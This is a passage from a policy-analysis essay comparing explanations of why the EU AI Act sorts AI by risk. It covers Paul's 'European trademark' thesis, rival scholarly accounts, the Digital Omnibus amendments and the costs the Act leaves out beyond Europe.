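The Commission still predicts that trust will lead to wider use of AI and a more competitive Europe. Its public guide says that the Act ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". These are aims, and the delay makes it hard to test whether the Act is achieving them. No certified high-risk systems are on sale yet, so they cannot have won over hesitant buyers. The law might have reassured people in advance, but chatbots became cheap and familiar in the same years, so a rise in AI use would not show that the law had caused it.

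Firms could plausibly profit from compliance. Crum argues that AI companies cannot guarantee trust by themselves, because the dangers are so uncertain, and so have an interest in the state vouching for their products. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom he cites, thought the EU might gain a commercial advantage if consumers preferred AI that met high standards. The Commission has also invited firms to join the AI Pact and comply before they must, which they could then advertise.

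Evidence is lacking that customers pay more for compliant AI, and the companies that pressed for delay evidently did not expect to lose much by it. Their push for delay is only limited evidence against the brand, because a firm might value a certificate and still not want to pay for one before the standards exist.

More is known about the Act's influence abroad, though most of the discussion is still about what might happen. Bradford calls the export of EU rules the "Brussels effect". It can happen when governments copy a law, or when companies apply EU rules everywhere because running separate versions costs too much. The General Data Protection Regulation spread in both ways. It inspired privacy laws in California and Brazil, and firms such as Apple and Google extended its standards to their worldwide business.

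Crum expects less from the AI Act. A firm can easily sell different versions of an AI application in different countries, especially inside a car or a medical device, whereas a social network works best as one connected service. The law is also hard to copy because, apart from the bans and some transparency rules, it mostly prescribes procedures and leaves the details for later, and because its strategies for systems and models diverge. He therefore expects governments to borrow parts of one another's laws as they learn, and the bans are among the parts more likely to be borrowed.

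The early signs he reports fit this view. The declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 covered many of the same concerns as the Act but did not name it as a source, and the United States and Britain declined to sign. South Korea did pass an AI law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" systems. The law clearly resembles the Act, but that alone does not show that South Korea copied it.

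Crum's argument is weaker for the models themselves. He thought the AI market unlikely to become as concentrated as the market for internet platforms, partly because users can switch between models. But if a few developers supply most of the world, one company's decision to follow EU rules everywhere could matter a great deal. Almada and Radu, whom Crum discusses, also warn that the Act's influence abroad might not advance rights, because its product-safety methods are too limited to protect them and other countries would import the same weakness.

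### What Paul has written since

Paul's recent work puts more weight on that concentration. In *The AI Matrix* (2026), Mügge, Paul and Stan treat AI as the product of unequal power and ask who owns it, what the owners want and who can pay. They argue that large technology firms use their infrastructure and data to secure their dominance, while rivalry between China and the United States deepens other countries' dependence. In an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *AI is about politics* (2026), Mügge says the extent of this concentration struck him most while writing. He adds that governments can still steer AI and refuse it where it does not make people better off.

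The book continues Paul's earlier interest in how descriptions shape economies. It treats grand stories about AI as "rhetorical ammunition" in political fights. The University of Bergen's *New book unpacks the global politics of AI tech transformation* explains that such stories help mobilise regulation and public money, and that the results vary from place to place because of institutions and local resistance. The trademark of 2019 faces a difficulty if European firms build their products on American or Chinese models, because a European certificate may then earn trust for goods whose most valuable part comes from outside Europe.

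In *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, Paul and Åm (2025) examine Norway's AI sandbox and ask what Europe can learn from it. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which firms develop or test a product under an authority's guidance. Norway's Data Protection Authority runs its sandbox as part of the national AI strategy. According to the OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025), one aim is to help businesses understand what data protection law requires of them. The authority also enforces privacy law, so it advises firms that it may later have to investigate. Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox in operation by August 2027, and the Omnibus allows the AI Office to open another at EU level, with priority for smaller companies.

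## How Paul's explanation compares with others

Ten months before Paul's article appeared, two researchers in Denmark, Krarup and Horst (2023), reached a similar view of EU policy on AI in a different way. Their paper, *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making*, asks how the EU came to treat ethics and market-building as parts of one project. They searched EUR-Lex, the EU's online archive of legal and policy documents, and found about 1,500 documents from 1977 to 2021 that mentioned AI. The number rose from about three a year up to 2014 to 529 in 2021. "Market" and "single market" accompanied AI markedly more often than "ethics" did. The researchers then read 27 documents closely, most of them from the Commission, looking for tensions and contradictions.

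The word count is weak evidence by itself, because "market" appears in so much EU legislation, but the close reading is more convincing. In a 2018 paper on data, for example, the Commission argued that strong data protection creates trust, and that a data economy cannot thrive without it. Krarup and Horst found the same pattern in other documents, where the Commission described the market in ethical terms, as a source of prosperity and social progress, and often described ethics in market terms, such as consumer rights and consent. They conclude that market and ethics are inseparable and that single-market integration unifies the policy.

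This supports Paul's claim that the Commission's ethics were also an economic policy. But Krarup and Horst focus mostly on obstacles inside Europe, such as differing national rules and platforms that keep valuable data to themselves, whereas Paul focuses on building a market that can compete with the rest of the world. The difference is one of emphasis, because Krarup and Horst also found that the Commission was worried about Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers, and a firm that can sell the same recruitment software in 27 countries is better placed to compete with an American rival.

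Paul disagrees more seriously with Krarup and Horst about the effect of the Commission's language. In Paul's account, describing AI by its risks helped to create the market. Krarup and Horst explicitly distinguish their method from the study of performative language. They treat the single market as an old problem that officials inherit and can answer in many ways. Online platforms are one of their examples. A platform increases competition by bringing buyers and sellers together but reduces it by giving its owner data that rivals can't match, and describing the platform differently does not remove this conflict.

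Their account explains well why the Commission wanted one set of rules for AI. It explains much less about why those rules sort AI by risk, since common rules could have taken other forms. Paul's explanation adds the most on this point.

### Did the treaties dictate the language?

A sceptic could say that both studies wrongly present a legal formality as a purpose, since a law based on Article 114, the single-market article, needs a market justification whatever its drafters want. Krarup and Horst found that the Commission relied on this article for all five of the digital proposals they examined from 2020 and 2021. The legal scholars Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung strengthen this objection in *The European Union's AI Act*. They are not sure that the Act's legal bases are enough to cover public authorities or aims unrelated to the market, and they think a court challenge to parts of it could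 succeed. Drafters who shared that worry would have good reason to stress the Act's market aims.

The objection applies well to the text of the law but less well to what came before it. The 2019 document with the phrase about a European trademark did not propose a law, so it needed no legal basis. Article 114 also concerns the market inside the EU, so it gave the Commission no reason to write about Europe's reputation elsewhere.

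The treaty article also doesn't prescribe a method. Another of the five proposals became the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which Stockreiter (2025) compares with the AI Act in *The “Governance Turn” in EU Digital Policy*. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, submit to outside audits and give approved researchers access to data, whereas under the AI Act most providers of high-risk systems may check their own compliance. Both laws rest on the same treaty article, so it can't explain why the Commission chose to regulate AI as a class of certified products.

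Paul can therefore accept that passages about fragmented markets are weak evidence of motive and still rely on the trademark and the voluntary label for low-risk AI.

### Rights protected with product-safety tools

Many people see the Act mainly as a law about rights. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* describes a "rights-driven" model that constrains large technology companies and gives more power to users and smaller firms. Parts of the law fit this description and don't obviously help European firms sell software. Public bodies must assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they use it. People can complain to an authority and, in many cases, demand an explanation of a decision that a high-risk system helped make.

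Smuha and Yeung approve of the Act's aims but think it uses the wrong tools. Both worked with the Commission's expert group, Yeung as a member and Smuha as its coordinator until July 2019. They trace the problem to EU product-safety law, which lets most manufacturers declare their own products safe, often by following technical standards that private bodies write.

They cite a comparison of toy safety by Derek Larson and Sara Jordan. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where toymakers certify themselves, than in the United States, which requires independent checks. More watchful European authorities could account for some of that gap. Their other example shows that outside checks can fail too. About 40,000 women in France received breast implants made by PIP with industrial silicone. A German certifier had approved the company's quality system, but the rules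 did not require it to inspect the implants.

Respect for rights is harder to certify than the safety of a toy. Stockreiter points out that a standards committee can easily agree on how to measure the temperature in a refrigerator but has no comparable way to measure discrimination or an offence against human dignity. The Act nevertheless expects providers to judge whether the remaining risk to rights is "acceptable". A campaigner from Amnesty International told Stockreiter that fixing technical faults can make everything seem fine, when people should also ask which systems a society ought to accept. This is close to Paul's idea of a performative category, since a certificate may make a use of AI seem legitimate as well as safe.

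Stockreiter interviewed 16 people in Brussels, including Commission officials, experts and campaigners. One official said that a core purpose of the new digital laws was to strengthen the EU's position against the United States and China, so that it would not become a "technology taker". This independently supports the part of Paul's account that concerns global rivalry. But it is one official's view of a whole group of laws, and it does not explain the risk tiers.

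Smuha and Yeung agree with much of Paul's account. They write that the Commission's 2020 White Paper treated rights as "secondary concerns", and they rank the protection of citizens last among the Act's aims, after harmonising national laws and removing obstacles to trade. They also say the Commission, caught between industrial competition and public anxiety about technology, made a "brand" out of European values. The remaining disagreement is over whether the Commission chose weak tools because they suited the market or because it had used them for decades and underestimated how badly they fit.

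In June 2019 the expert group recommended a risk-based approach, together with a precautionary approach to unacceptable dangers and mandatory ethical standards for public bodies. The Commission's White Paper adopted the risk-based approach and ignored precaution, although the Commission proposed bans a year later. Paul could call this a typical case of officials selecting the description that suits a market. But the advice also counts against her explanation. Many members of the group, about half of whom came from universities and civil society, were worried about rights, and the group still recommended sorting AI by risk. Choosing a risk-based approach therefore does not by itself show a commercial motive.

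### A sound method, badly applied

Other critics say that regulating by risk was the right idea but that the EU carried it out badly. This argument still needs an answer on its merits, even though technology companies have an interest in it and a tech industry association supported one legal scholar's paper that makes it.

Some critics argue that a regulator that based its rules on risk would gather evidence of harm, weigh it against a system's benefits and look at how people use the system in practice, and that the EU did little of this. The Commission acknowledged that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Lawmakers gave no method for choosing the uses on the high-risk list, and they bargained over the entries. Simple, predictable software can fall into the same class as a system that keeps learning after its sale. A general-purpose model can fall below the computing threshold and be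 just as dangerous as a larger one. These critics think the Commission can fix much of this by issuing guidelines and using its powers to amend the list and the threshold.

Paul calls the Act's approach only "nominally" risk-based, and her account can explain why measurements of risk are missing. If the Commission wanted categories in order to build a market, it had little need to measure anything. But there is a simpler explanation. The Act covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Nobody can calculate how much unfairness in hiring makes software "high-risk" in the way engineers can estimate how often a brake will fail, because the threshold depends on how much one values equality against speed or cost. The list of high-risk uses would have been political even with better data, and even if nobody in Brussels had been thinking about exports.

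The official emphasis on trust gives more support to Paul's explanation. People subject to a high-risk system usually have little choice about it. A job applicant who distrusts the ranking software can't ask the employer to switch it off, but the employer can refuse to buy software it distrusts. A mark of trustworthiness therefore helps sell these systems mainly by reassuring buyers.

If the EU simply applied a good method badly, some of its rules should be too strict and others too lax, with no consistent pattern. If Paul is right, the mistakes should tend to produce rules that look strict to customers and cost firms little. The Act's combination of prominent bans and self-assessment fits her account, but its heavy paperwork for harmless software that happens to fall in a listed area does not, because it burdens European sellers without making their products more trustworthy.

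### What each explanation predicts

The explanations are easier to compare through their predictions about the original tiers and any later loosening. The predictions below are inferences from each position, and its supporters might word them differently.

| Explanation | Expected shape of the tiers | Expected loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories build a competitive market | Visible bans, a certified class of goods, few duties for most products | Lower costs for firms, but the tiers and the CE mark stay |
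| Single-market integration | Common EU rules, in whatever form | Weaker rules, but no return to separate national ones |
| Limits of the EU's legal powers | Market language in the law, with no particular need for tiers | No clear prediction |
| Rights protected with weak tools | Bans and duties where rights are in danger, with checks left to firms | Less paperwork, but resistance to cuts that affect people's rights |
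| Risk method badly applied | A list that reflects bargaining more than evidence | Fewer duties where the evidence shows little danger |

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, offer some support for almost every explanation. Lawmakers kept the risk tiers and the CE mark. They also kept the rules at EU level and gave the Commission's AI Office more to supervise, as one would expect from an account based on integration. The narrower definition of a safety component looks like a correction to the risk method, and the new ban on using AI to make sexual images of people without their consent looks like a protection of rights.

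The postponement of duties for high-risk systems is the hardest change to interpret. It fits Paul's thesis because a competition state regulates when it expects an advantage and holds back when the cost seems too high. On this reading, the Commission kept the same goal between 2021 and 2026 and changed only its view of how to reach it.

Lobbying would explain the delay equally well. Krarup and Horst cite a report that more than 600 technology companies spent a total of €97 million a year lobbying the EU institutions. Companies facing a new expense would ask for more time whatever the Commission had originally wanted from the law. The Commission may also have changed its priorities. Csernatoni, who warned about the turn to deregulation, describes the EU's earlier approach as strongly precautionary and driven by ethics. If she is right, the Commission put ethics first for a time and later gave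 it less weight. The technical standards were also late, so even a Commission devoted to rights might have had to wait.

Paul's explanation would be impossible to disprove if strict rules counted as evidence that the Commission is building a brand, and relaxed rules as evidence that it is saving the same industry money. To be testable, the explanation has to rule out some outcomes, such as the Commission giving up the tiers or the mark to please firms, or defending a costly protection of no commercial use against the industry's objections. The new ban on sexual images is a weak test, since few companies would want to defend that trade in public.

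Better evidence may exist in the EU's files. Researchers could compare successive drafts of the amendments with companies' requests to see whether the wording moved towards them, which would point to lobbying. If the Commission's priorities changed, there should be instructions from its leadership, probably affecting other fields of law at the same time. The best evidence for Paul's explanation would be a note from before April 2021 in which officials preferred the risk tiers to another design because the tiers would help European firms sell their products.

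The Commission's future decisions will also provide evidence. It can add new uses to the high-risk list, and it could justify an addition by citing measured harm, complaints about rights or the effect on trade. Its reasons across a series of these cases would be better evidence than the preamble of one law.

### Reading motives from documents and interviews

Many people with different aims write and approve a Commission document. Krarup and Horst draw on Nicolas Jabko, who showed that the Commission had long used a deliberately vague idea of "the market" to win over governments with incompatible interests. "Trustworthy AI" may have worked similarly. If one department wanted exports and another wanted to prevent discrimination, both could support the phrase, and there would be no single motive behind it.

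Interviews can bring out disagreements that never reached the published text. But officials interviewed afterwards know how the public has received the law, and they may remember having a strategy when they mostly acted in haste. Stockreiter leaves most of her Commission sources unnamed, so a reader can't tell whether the official who feared becoming a "technology taker" had worked on the AI Act at all. Smuha and Yeung have inside knowledge but also a stake in the story, because the Commission set aside some of their group's advice.

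Paul, Krarup and Horst, and Smuha and Yeung also draw much of their evidence from the same Commission policy papers, published from 2018 to 2021. Their agreement that the market came first therefore confirms that the papers support this reading, but it is not independent evidence of what officials wanted. Paul's claim that the risk categories made a European trademark possible is safer than a claim about intentions, because anyone can check it against the texts and the rules that followed.

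### Costs outside Europe

These explanations are about European firms and citizens. *Peace and Prosperity for the Digital Age* (Carmel and Paul, 2022), an earlier commentary on the 2021 proposal, lists harms that AI causes to other people, including environmental damage from mining rare metals, heavy carbon emissions and the poorly paid online piecework behind many systems. Carmel and Paul recognise that the proposal aimed both to make AI fairer and to create economic growth.

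Carmel and Paul argue that the picture of Europe as a principled leader between the United States and China hides a colonial side of AI policy. They see a similar omission in the EU's account of its own history as one of peace and prosperity through a common market, beginning with Robert Schuman's 1950 plan to pool French and German coal and steel. They point out that this account leaves out Schuman's hope of revitalising Europe by "developing Africa". *‘Rescuing Europe’ and ‘balancing powers’* makes the related argument that "digital sovereignty", the EU's term for control over its own technology, echoes colonial thinking.

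As a claim about motive, this is weaker than the argument about the trademark. A resemblance between Schuman's plan and a law drafted some seventy years later does not show that the law's drafters shared his aims, and American and Chinese AI also depends on mines and cheap labour.

The critique is more useful for showing what the risk tiers leave out. The tiers sort AI systems by intended use, and the Act's requirements on training data concern its quality. A recruitment tool could therefore pass every check and carry the CE mark even if the workers abroad who labelled its data earned almost nothing. The Commission did not describe their pay as a risk of AI, so the Act has no rule about it, and a European employer could trust the product without knowing about these workers.
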